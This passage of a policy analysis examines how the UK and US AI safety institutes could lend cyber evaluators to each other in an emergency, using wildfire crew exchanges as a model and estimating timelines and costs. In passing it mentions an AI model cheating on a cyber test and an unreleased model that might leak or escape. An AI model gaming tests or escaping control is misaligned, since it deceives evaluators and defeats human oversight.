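Congress bars the departments from spending money on foreign crews to fight fires unless the Secretary determines that no American crews are "reasonably available". A shortage is fairly easy to show when fires are burning across several states and every region is asking for help. It would be harder to show for AI evaluators, because American companies employ many people with the right skills, even if few would work for the government at short notice.

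The law also deals with harm a visitor might cause. Since 2011, section 1856n-1 has let the US agree to treat a foreign firefighter on official duty as a federal employee for liability purposes. If an Australian firefighter's controlled burn in Oregon destroyed a barn, the farmer could sue only the US government, not the firefighter or the Australian fire service. In return, the foreign service must accept liability for American firefighters working in its country, and arrange and pay for their legal defence.

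Except for certain purposes, a visiting foreign specialist doesn't become a US employee. An American sent abroad is still on duty for the US government, which helps them get compensation if they are injured.

### Agreeing the terms before the fires start

The law leaves most practical details to the fire services. Since 2017 the US and Australia have had a general arrangement for exchanging firefighters, and an operating plan sets out how to use it. Officials signed the latest plan, the National Interagency Fire Center's *Operating Plan for the Exchange of Wildland Fire Management Resources* (2026), in early June, just before the busiest part of the American fire season.

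The plan is only a "pre-contractual understanding", so it doesn't oblige either country to send anyone. But once the two sides agree on a particular request, they have a binding contract that includes all the plan's terms. This approach could suit the AI institutes, which need binding promises about money and liability but may not want to promise a number of staff.

The plan's main terms are:

- **Pay:** The sending service keeps paying its people and charges the host a daily flat rate, agreed before they leave. The rate covers wages, overtime and hazard pay, and falls by half on rest days. The host pays for travel, food and accommodation separately if it can't provide them.
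- **Qualifications:** The two sides agree on the training, fitness and experience that each job requires. The host then accepts the visitor's qualifications from home as proof of competence.
- **Injury:** The sending service's insurance covers its people, and the host repays any extra insurance costs that result from a claim.
- **Damage:** The host takes on liability for anything visitors do in good faith as part of their duties, and runs the legal defence. This doesn't cover reckless behaviour.
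- **Recall:** The sending service can bring its people home at 72 hours' notice, although the model request form attached to the plan says 24.

CAISI couldn't simply copy the clause on damage, because it depends on an American liability law written for visiting firefighters. The clauses on qualifications and recall would be easier to copy, because they don't depend on such a law.

Each country also has one office that handles requests. The Americans use the National Interagency Coordination Center in Boise, Idaho, and the Australians use a centre in Melbourne run by AFAC, the council of Australian and New Zealand fire and emergency services. The sending country posts a liaison officer to the host's office, often before the main group arrives. This officer helps decide who should come and deals with problems during the deployment.

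Staff at these offices know each other before an emergency. AFAC describes meetings in Boise at which Australian, Canadian and American staff reviewed the Canadian and US operating plans. They also worked on a "crosswalk", a table matching each country's job titles and qualifications to the others'. An Australian official who gets a request for a particular kind of supervisor can use the table to find the equivalent Australian job.

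### Getting people across the border

The National Interagency Fire Center's *International Mobilization Guide* (2026) explains how Americans take assignments abroad. The normal paperwork for a federal employee's foreign assignment takes up to six weeks. Staff can do much of it before any request arrives, and agencies can speed up parts of the rest in an emergency.

The coordination centre cancels an order for an American firefighter unless their documents are in at least 72 hours before the firefighter is due. The US ambassador's office must also approve the trip through an electronic system. Federal employees normally need an official passport for work abroad, but firefighters can use their personal ones because of the urgency. An evaluator on a secondment might not get the same exception, since the guide applies only to firefighting.

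Firefighting assignments in Canada typically last 14 days, and those in Australia and New Zealand 28 to 30. The requesting country repays the sending country for salaries, travel, accommodation and other costs. Defence exchanges involve less accounting because each side covers its own people's costs. But repayment makes more sense for fires, because one country may need a lot of help in a bad year and have no chance to return it for some time.

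The fire agreements don't require a security clearance, and nationality matters mainly at the border. Under the US–Australia plan, the sending service should give border officials each person's citizenship and passport details, if possible 72 hours before departure. A criminal conviction can prevent someone from entering, and immigration officers can refuse anyone. An Australian fire service sending an Indian citizen would therefore need to check the visa rules, but not whether the US shares classified information with India.

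### The American fire season of 2026

In July 2026 Australia and New Zealand sent a first group of 74 people to the western US. They worked on 12 major fires, according to Forest Fire Management Victoria's *FFMVic answers the call during one of America's toughest wildfire seasons*. Some supervised American crews.

As of 5 August, the US had made only an "indicative" request to New Zealand for a second group, according to Fire and Emergency New Zealand's *First Responders* (2026). New Zealand was checking who might be available in case the request became formal. Six days later, 57 New Zealanders left for the US.

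The Australian and New Zealand fire personnel had orientation and briefings in Boise on 14 and 15 August, according to States Newsroom's *Australia and New Zealand fire personnel arriving in Boise to help fight* (2026). They already met American qualification standards but still had to learn about local methods and equipment. After the briefings, they could have started work on a fire about eleven days after New Zealand described the request as indicative.

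The second group of 241 people from Australia and New Zealand brought the total to more than 300. The crews' liaison officer called it their largest deployment to the US, according to KIVI's *Largest ever U.S. deployment of Australian, New Zealand firefighters arrive in Boise*.

These dates make the process look a little faster than it was. Fire and Emergency New Zealand's *Major deployment of firefighters heading to the US this week* (2026) says regional coordinators had been checking "for weeks" that people met the requirements for experience, qualifications and fitness. The service was able to start looking for people before it had a firm request because it already knew what the Americans would ask for.

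More than 29,000 people were assigned to fires in the US in mid-August, according to Woodhouse's *Australia and New Zealand send over 240 firefighters to help battle U.S. wildfires* (2026), and the visitors made up only about 1% of them. But some visitors had skills in particularly short supply. The first five New Zealanders filled specialist jobs in the teams that manage large fires. They left on 24 July and returned on 29 August, after two 14-day rotations with three days' rest in between, according to Fire and Emergency New Zealand's *Fire and Emergency welcomes home first deployment from North American wildfires* (2026).

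It is hard to tell how much difference the visitors made. The American guide requires officials to review each deployment afterwards, but there appears to be no independent study of whether foreign crews helped put fires out sooner. New Zealand's fire service says its people came home with useful experience of large fires, which is plausible, but the service is judging its own programme.

The countries' behaviour is better evidence, because they keep asking each other for help and paying for it. The US sent 2,774 firefighters to Canada in 2023, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *International Support*. In August 2026 the Australian and New Zealand liaison officer said he had "no doubt" that the two countries would ask the Americans for help in their own next fire season, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Western US firefighters are getting backup from Australia and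 New Zealand* (2026).

### Where the comparison fails

A visiting firefighter in Boise doesn't need access to secrets and can start work after collecting a radio and attending the briefings. An AI evaluator may need a security clearance, a company's permission to use an unreleased model and perhaps an export licence. An operating plan between the institutes couldn't settle all of these, because it wouldn't bind AI companies, intelligence agencies or the White House.

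Most American agencies restrict which government laptops and phones their staff can take abroad, and typically wipe the devices when staff return. This causes some trouble even for fire crews, though a crew can manage with two laptops for 20 people, as in the guide's example. AI evaluators do nearly all their work on computers, so a similar restriction would affect them much more.

The fire services can also usually spare people. New Zealand sends people to North America during its winter, when it has fewer fires. AI has no comparable off-season, and if a new model turned out to be unusually good at attacking computer networks, both institutes would probably want their best cyber evaluators at home at the same time.

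The US and Canada also help each other fight fires, even though they are in the same hemisphere, because a bad year in one country can be manageable in the other. But in August 2026 both had severe fires and asked Australia and New Zealand for help. The UK and US AI institutes would be in a similar position if they faced the same emergency, but they would have no equally experienced partner on the other side of the world, since Australia's AI institute is new.

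The difference in the number of available specialists may matter most. New Zealand drew its 57 people from the fire service, the conservation department, forestry companies and the armed forces. If one had dropped out, coordinators could have looked for someone else with the same qualification. AISI's technical staff specialise in different subjects, and perhaps only a few could lead a particular kind of test. Replacing someone would be even harder for CAISI, which is smaller.

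The institutes also have no equivalent of the firefighters' qualifications. The fire services can request a "Safety Officer" or a "Helicopter Supervisor" and have a good idea of what they will get. No recognised certificate shows that someone can tell whether a model has cheated on a cyber test, so CAISI would have to ask for a person by name, or describe the problem and trust AISI to choose. The institutes could write their own list of skills and agree what each one means, but they would need to keep revising it as the models and tests changed.

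Finally, firefighters have to be at the fire, while evaluators can often help without travelling, as the institutes' joint tests suggest. A slow loan process therefore hinders the institutes less than it would hinder the fire services, and they have less reason to put work into setting up a faster one.

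## How fast could an expert be lent in an emergency, and would it help?

Without preparation, moving an evaluator from one institute to the other would probably take about two months. Someone whose approvals were already in place could start within a week. The loan would help most if the host lacked that person's skill and the home institute had nothing equally urgent for them to do. Otherwise, the institutes would usually do better to share the work from their own offices.

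### A request on a Monday

Suppose one institute finds on a Monday that an unreleased American model can break into well-defended company networks. Nobody at the institute can judge how far the result applies to real networks, so it asks the other institute to lend it a cyber evaluator for 30 days.

Nobody appears to have published a timetable for such a loan. The one below uses official processing times where they exist. The other figures are based on the assumption that officials would treat the request as urgent but still follow their own rules. All figures are in calendar days, and a zero means that the institutes finished the step before the emergency.

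| Step | No preparation | Signed template only | Named person already approved | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both directions** | | | | |
| Choose the person and release them | 7 | 7 | 1 | Assumption |
| Write and sign the agreement | 28 | 3 | 0 | Welsh Government minimum for an ordinary secondment; the 3 is an assumption |
| Get the company's consent and an answer on export rules | 30 | 30 | 2 | Assumption |
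| Travel | 2 | 2 | 2 | Assumption |
| **To Washington** | | | | |
| Notice for a foreign guest at NIST | 30 | 30 | 0 | Official minimum |
| US visa | 21 | 21 | 0 | Assumption |
| **To London** | | | | |
| State Department authorisation | 30 | 30 | 0 | Assumption |
| Paperwork for a federal employee's foreign assignment | 42 | 42 | 0 | Official maximum |
| British visa | 21 | 21 | 0 | Official normal time |
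| British baseline check | 10 | 10 | 0 | Job board's estimate |
| **Days until work starts in Washington** | **60** | **60** | **7** | Longest chain |
| **Days until work starts in London** | **67** | **51** | **7** | Longest chain |

*How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK*, from Security Cleared Jobs, estimates that the baseline check takes five to ten days.

AISI must first choose someone to send to Washington, because every other step requires a name. The lawyers can then write the agreement while the company decides whether to consent and NIST's notice period runs. The visa probably has to wait for NIST's security office, because NIST is unlikely to sponsor a visitor before that office has approved them. The longest sequence of steps therefore takes 60 days: 7 to choose the person, 30 for the notice period, 21 for the visa and 2 for travel.

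A signed template doesn't shorten that chain. The lawyers would finish sooner, but the expert would still be waiting for NIST and the visa. A template would save time only if drafting took more than 51 days. That could happen if the Commerce Department treated the loan as an international agreement, because its General Counsel normally gets the text 60 days before signing. With two weeks for drafting as well, the expert would start on day 83. The template would mainly protect against a long delay like this.

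A template agreement saves 16 days when lending an American expert to London. Without one, it takes 7 days to choose the person, then 28 for the agreement, 30 for the authorisation and 2 for travel. The State Department would probably want to see the terms, including whether Britain repays the costs, before authorising the loan. With a template, the authorisation starts much earlier, and the paperwork for the foreign assignment becomes the slowest part, though American agencies can speed up some of it in an emergency.

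If the host asks for a named person who already has every approval, the home institute can release them on Tuesday. The company and the Commerce Department confirm by Thursday that nothing has changed. The expert travels on Friday and Saturday and starts work the following Monday.

The wait would be 7 days only if officials approved the expert before an emergency. It is unclear whether NIST would accept a guest with no start date, or whether the State Department would authorise a loan that Britain hadn't yet requested. A visa may also be hard to get for a job that might never happen. If the expert had to apply for one after the request, the wait would rise to 24 days, whether they were going to the US or the UK.

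Recent events suggest that an expert would have to be lent quickly to help. The June 2026 ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models lasted 18 days, and the dispute over AISI's access that autumn lasted 17. An evaluator sent without advance preparation would have arrived too late for either.

### If the work is classified

A British evaluator who already has a clearance wouldn't necessarily wait any longer, because a classified visit can be arranged alongside the other steps. British contractors allow 20 working days, or about 28 calendar days, to arrange one. Someone who first needed a Security Check would start on about day 62 if the vetting agency met its 25-day target. Someone who needed Developed Vetting would start on about day 132.

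Those targets don't cover the slowest 15% of cases. The agency has met them since April 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government Departments* (2025), but the NAO reported that 72% of Security Check clearances took longer than 25 days in 2022–23.

An American without a clearance would need about 122 days to get a Secret clearance and reach London, or 185 days with a Top Secret one, if confirming the clearance to the British also took 28 days. That is too long for an emergency, so the institutes should either choose people who already have clearances or keep the borrowed expert on unclassified work.

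### What a standby arrangement would contain

Research on AI crises in general gives some support for preparing in advance. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) considers 28 imagined crises, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system, and assesses which of 13 government capabilities a competent state could use in time without specific preparation. Only one looked easy to improvise. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two people rating each capability, and they treat the results as tentative. But they suggest two steps that require few resources and would suit the institutes: choosing a lead body for each kind of crisis, and checking in advance the working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators.

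Mengesha (2026), in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, looked at nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity. Organisations in those fields promise in advance to notify each other, use compatible procedures and have regular places to meet. They learned this mostly over decades of practice. Mengesha argues that governments may not be able to learn the same way, because AI crises could be too severe and leave too little time.

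For the two institutes, a standby arrangement could look like this:

| Part | A workable version | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Named roster | Three experts on each side and a deputy for each, reviewed every three months | The institutes and the people named |
| Clearances certified in advance | A standing confirmation for people who already have one | Security officials in both governments |
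| Company consent | A clause in each testing agreement that covers the people on the roster | Each AI company, and the Commerce Department on exports |
| Model secondment agreement | Standard terms, with a one-page form for each loan | Both departments' lawyers, and the State Department for Americans |
| Funding line | About £120,000 a year | AISI's department |
| Yearly exercise | A practice request that ends with someone at a desk, running a test | The institutes |
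| Right of recall | Return home at 72 hours' notice | The institutes, in the agreement |

The roster should list skills as well as names, because the host will know what problem it has but may not know who can solve it. It should exclude people whose citizenship, shares or former employer would slow down the approvals. That may leave so few candidates that CAISI would struggle to name even three people and three deputies, but a roster of one or two people would still be better than none.

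Funding is the easiest part of an emergency loan. Thirty days of an expert's time would cost about £12,000 at AISI's top salary below senior level. Assuming another £8,000 for flights, accommodation and insurance, each loan would cost about £20,000, and six a year would take less than 0.2% of AISI's budget. Britain could also pay for loans of American staff.

The exercise would show whether the other parts work. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that companies and government agencies run regular tabletop simulations, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency. It also suggests that a company in trouble could call on outside experts vetted beforehand. Talking wouldn't be enough for the institutes, because the likely faults are a badge that doesn't open the door or an account that can't reach the test network. They could use scenarios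 like those of Mengesha and colleagues, which raise few secrecy problems because they come from published sources.

The UK could hold the exercise alongside a meeting of the international network of institutes, which it has coordinated since December 2025. According to DSIT, AISI's parent department at the time, the network met that month in San Diego during NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. But a three-day exercise at NIST would count towards a foreign visitor's limit of 14 days a year, and the same person might need those days in an emergency.

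### Laws, ministers and the institutes

Existing powers would probably be enough for this arrangement, so neither Congress nor Parliament would have to pass a law.

New laws would still solve some problems. Congress could give NIST the same emergency and liability powers it created for borrowing foreign firefighters. A British law could force AI companies to give AISI their models, but it wouldn't settle what a British secondee could see in Washington.

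A few decisions belong to ministers or to officials acting for them:

- The US Secretary of State would have to approve loans of Americans, ideally for the whole roster at once.
- The US Commerce Secretary would have to promise that export restrictions wouldn't cut off a British expert in the middle of a test.
- A British minister might have to issue a certificate for an American who would do non-technical work.

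The institutes' own lawyers and managers could do the rest within a few months, without waiting for a new deal between the governments. They could write the roster, agree on what each skill means, draft the terms and run the exercise. Mengesha suggests that openness about plans may improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments. That may be too hopeful here, since the White House could stop a loan whatever the institutes had agreed, but it is still a reason to start with the easier steps.

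### Published proposals and their critics

Several researchers have recommended staff exchanges between AI institutes, mostly to share knowledge rather than to respond to emergencies. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson suggested in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that research exchanges could be among the network's first joint activities because they are relatively inexpensive, but gave no cost estimate. They also warned that any collaboration takes staff time and capacity, so the network should attempt only a few projects.

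*Safer together*, an article about a report by the think tank The Future Society, calls personnel exchanges "crucial" for transferring knowledge between pairs of institutes. It also recommends that institutes agree on emergency communication and joint evaluations so they can respond faster to incidents. But it warns them not to depend on each other for critical safety work, because political shifts or diplomatic tensions could end the cooperation. The access dispute of September 2026 was a mild example. If CAISI relied on AISI for all its network attack expertise, a trade dispute could leave it without any.

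*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to build on the UK–US memorandum, including its passage on staff exchanges. The paper's long-term aim is an international agency that would check AI developers somewhat as inspectors check nuclear sites. This is much more ambitious than a 30-day loan, and the memorandum is a weak foundation for it because the governments promised only to explore exchanges.

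The closest thing to a detailed scheme is in *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which covers AISI and the European Union's AI Office rather than the UK and US institutes. It sorts the two bodies' possible joint work into four levels, from close collaboration to complete separation. *Looking Ahead* puts talent exchanges under collaboration, but would have each body separately conduct evaluations that involve sensitive information or access to models.

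An emergency loan meets only some of the criteria that Thurnherr and colleagues set for collaboration. They favour it when a problem is urgent and neither body can solve it alone, which fits the Monday request well. But they also want the work to involve little sensitive information, and testing an unreleased model that can attack networks involves a lot. The UK and US may be able to accept more risk than the UK and the EU, because the UK and US already share intelligence and the EU's AI Office is a regulator.

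*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by Adan, Guest and Araujo, raises a harder problem. An institute might not want to share its techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, since rivals could use them to build more powerful systems. Those techniques are a large part of a borrowed evaluator's value. Companies might also be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew others would see the results. The paper is about a network of ten members, and it suggests that institutes with existing intelligence ties could share more. It also proposes a small, jointly funded secretariat with permanent British and American posts and others that rotate.

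Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn the institute not to overstretch them. They weren't writing about loans, but lending out experts is one way to overstretch the staff.

### Days gained and days lost

In a 30-day loan, the home institute loses about 21 working days of an expert's time, plus some for travel and paperwork. The host gains less than that, because the expert has to learn its systems and the host's staff have to supervise.

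A day lost at home may matter less than a day gained in an emergency. Let *v* be the value of a day's work at home, compared with a day on the host's problem. If *v* is ½, the home institute's work is half as valuable. Then:

Net help = (days on the task − induction − supervision) − *v* × (days on the task + travel and paperwork)

All the inputs below are assumptions:

| | 30 days, no preparation | 30 days, named person | Six months |
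|---|---|---|---|
| Days on the task | 21 | 21 | 125 |
| Induction | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Supervision by host staff | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Travel and paperwork | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Useful days for the host | 11 | 16 | 110 |
| Days lost at home | 27 | 24 | 131 |
| Net help if *v* is ¼ | 4.3 | 10 | 77.3 |
| Net help if *v* is ½ | −2.5 | 4 | 44.5 |
| *v* at which the loan stops helping | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Lending an expert without preparation is worthwhile only if work on the host's problem is about two and a half times as valuable as the expert's normal work. Preparation makes the loan faster and lowers that threshold to one and a half times, because the expert spends less of a short stay getting accounts and permissions.

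Supervision could easily take more time than the table allows, because a foreign guest on a short stay generally needs an escort. If a CAISI scientist had to spend half of each day escorting the guest, supervision would take 10.5 days and the named person's useful days would fall from 16 to 8.5. Induction could be quicker than assumed if both sides already used the same software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use AISI's evaluation tool Inspect.

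The six-month loan is a better way to build skill before an emergency than to respond to one. Its advantage is that the expert has to learn the systems only once. But it would be hard to recall someone from a long project, and few managers would give up a good evaluator for half a year because of one alarming test.

This calculation leaves out two possible benefits. The expert may learn something useful and bring it home, though nobody seems to have measured this. The host may also be unable to do the task without help, in which case *v* could be very low. At a *v* of 0.1, the named person's loan gives almost 14 days of net help.

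Timing can matter more than all of this. In a 30-day emergency, an expert who arrived after 60 days would be too late to help, while the named person would be there for about 17 working days.

Even timely expertise may not decide the outcome, because a borrowed evaluator can tell ministers how dangerous a model is, but someone else has to restrict it. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions was useful in a wide range of crises, but it could stop the crisis without severe side effects in only 4% of scenarios. Restricting the release or use of a model could do so in 32%.

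### If both countries need the same evaluator

The most serious objection to a standby arrangement is that the same AI crisis could hit both countries at once. If a dangerous model is available online, criminals can use it against British and American networks on the same day. The home institute's work is then as urgent as the host's, so *v* rises to 1. Lending the named person then causes a net loss of 8 days, and an unprepared loan causes a net loss of 16.

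The strain on the UK is already growing. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript in which the prime minister told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November alone than in the previous six months combined. This makes it less safe to assume that the UK would be having a quiet month when asked to lend an expert, though it doesn't show how many of the attacks needed AISI's help or whether American agencies were under the same pressure.

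The objection doesn't apply equally to every emergency. In the Monday example, the model is unreleased, so nobody can use it for attacks unless it leaks or escapes. The institutes have to find out how dangerous it is before the company decides what to do. AISI might well have a cyber evaluator on less urgent work that week. An emergency might also need different skills in each country, such as a microbiologist in London and a network specialist in Washington.

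A shared crisis can be a reason to work together, because both governments can use the same test results. Each would want to know what the model can do, which safeguards stop it and how much help an attacker would need. If each institute ran half the tests, neither would have to lend anyone. The international network divided its third joint exercise this way, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity.

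The institutes shouldn't divide all their work between them, because a mistake in one team's test would then mislead both governments. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that both institutes interpret the results when the methods are uncertain. Each institute would also need its own staff to brief ministers and advise public bodies, since a foreign colleague couldn't easily do that.

Other countries might lend someone instead. In April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). But many governments mainly wanted to learn from AISI, so they may have few experts to spare, and a global crisis would affect them too.

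The right of recall protects the home institute, but the host could lose its expert just as the crisis gets worse. The institutes would do better to agree in advance that if both declare an emergency, the loan ends and the expert continues the most urgent test from home.

### Remote help, short visits and liaison officers

Remote help could begin on the Tuesday or Wednesday if the company already let both institutes test the model. Suppose an AISI evaluator spent half of each day on CAISI's problem for 21 working days, and two days of that time went to coordination. CAISI would gain 8.5 useful days and AISI would lose 10.5. The help would be worthwhile as long as *v* was below 0.81, a higher limit than for either 30-day loan. The evaluator could also return to AISI's own work within minutes.

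London and Washington share only about three hours of a nine-to-five working day. This matters more when an AI agent does something unexpected and someone has to decide at once whether to stop it than it does for long automated runs, which one team can start in the afternoon and the other can check the next morning.

Remote help fails when the model or its transcripts can't leave the host's systems, or when AISI has lost access to the model, as in the autumn of 2026. The institutes could at least decide beforehand which results they will share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends sharing some categories of information with the wider network, withholding others and judging the rest case by case. The UK and US would benefit from a similar list for sharing with each other, because an emergency is a bad time to start judging cases.

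A short visit is the best way to handle material that has to stay in the building. NIST needs 24 hours' notice for a foreign visitor, but a British official would also need a visa. Assuming the visa took 10 days, the visitor could start about two weeks after the request. A 14-day visit includes 10 working days. After two days of induction and three of supervision, CAISI would gain five useful days and AISI would lose 12. That ratio is about the same as for an unprepared 30-day loan, but the help would come more than six weeks sooner. The visitor could use the time to read restricted transcripts and fix the test, then continue from London on AISI's own systems.

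Short visits to London should be simpler, since they probably don't need a formal loan, and visits for meetings probably don't need a visa. Hands-on work at AISI might still need a visa.

A permanent liaison officer would already be at the host institute on Monday. The officer would represent the home institute rather than work for the host, which avoids much of the law on lending staff. They probably wouldn't have the exact skill the host needed, but they would know who did, which files that person would need and whom to ask for access. If this cut the time to choose someone from seven days to two, every later step could start five days earlier.

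Emergency help alone wouldn't justify a full-time post, because a liaison officer works about 220 days a year and most weeks have no emergency. The officer would also have to be useful in ordinary weeks, for example by planning joint tests and explaining each institute's results to the other. AISI could spare someone more easily than CAISI, so a sensible start would be to post a British officer to CAISI without requiring an American in return. If the network created the secretariat that Adan and colleagues propose, an American posted there could do a similar job for CAISI.
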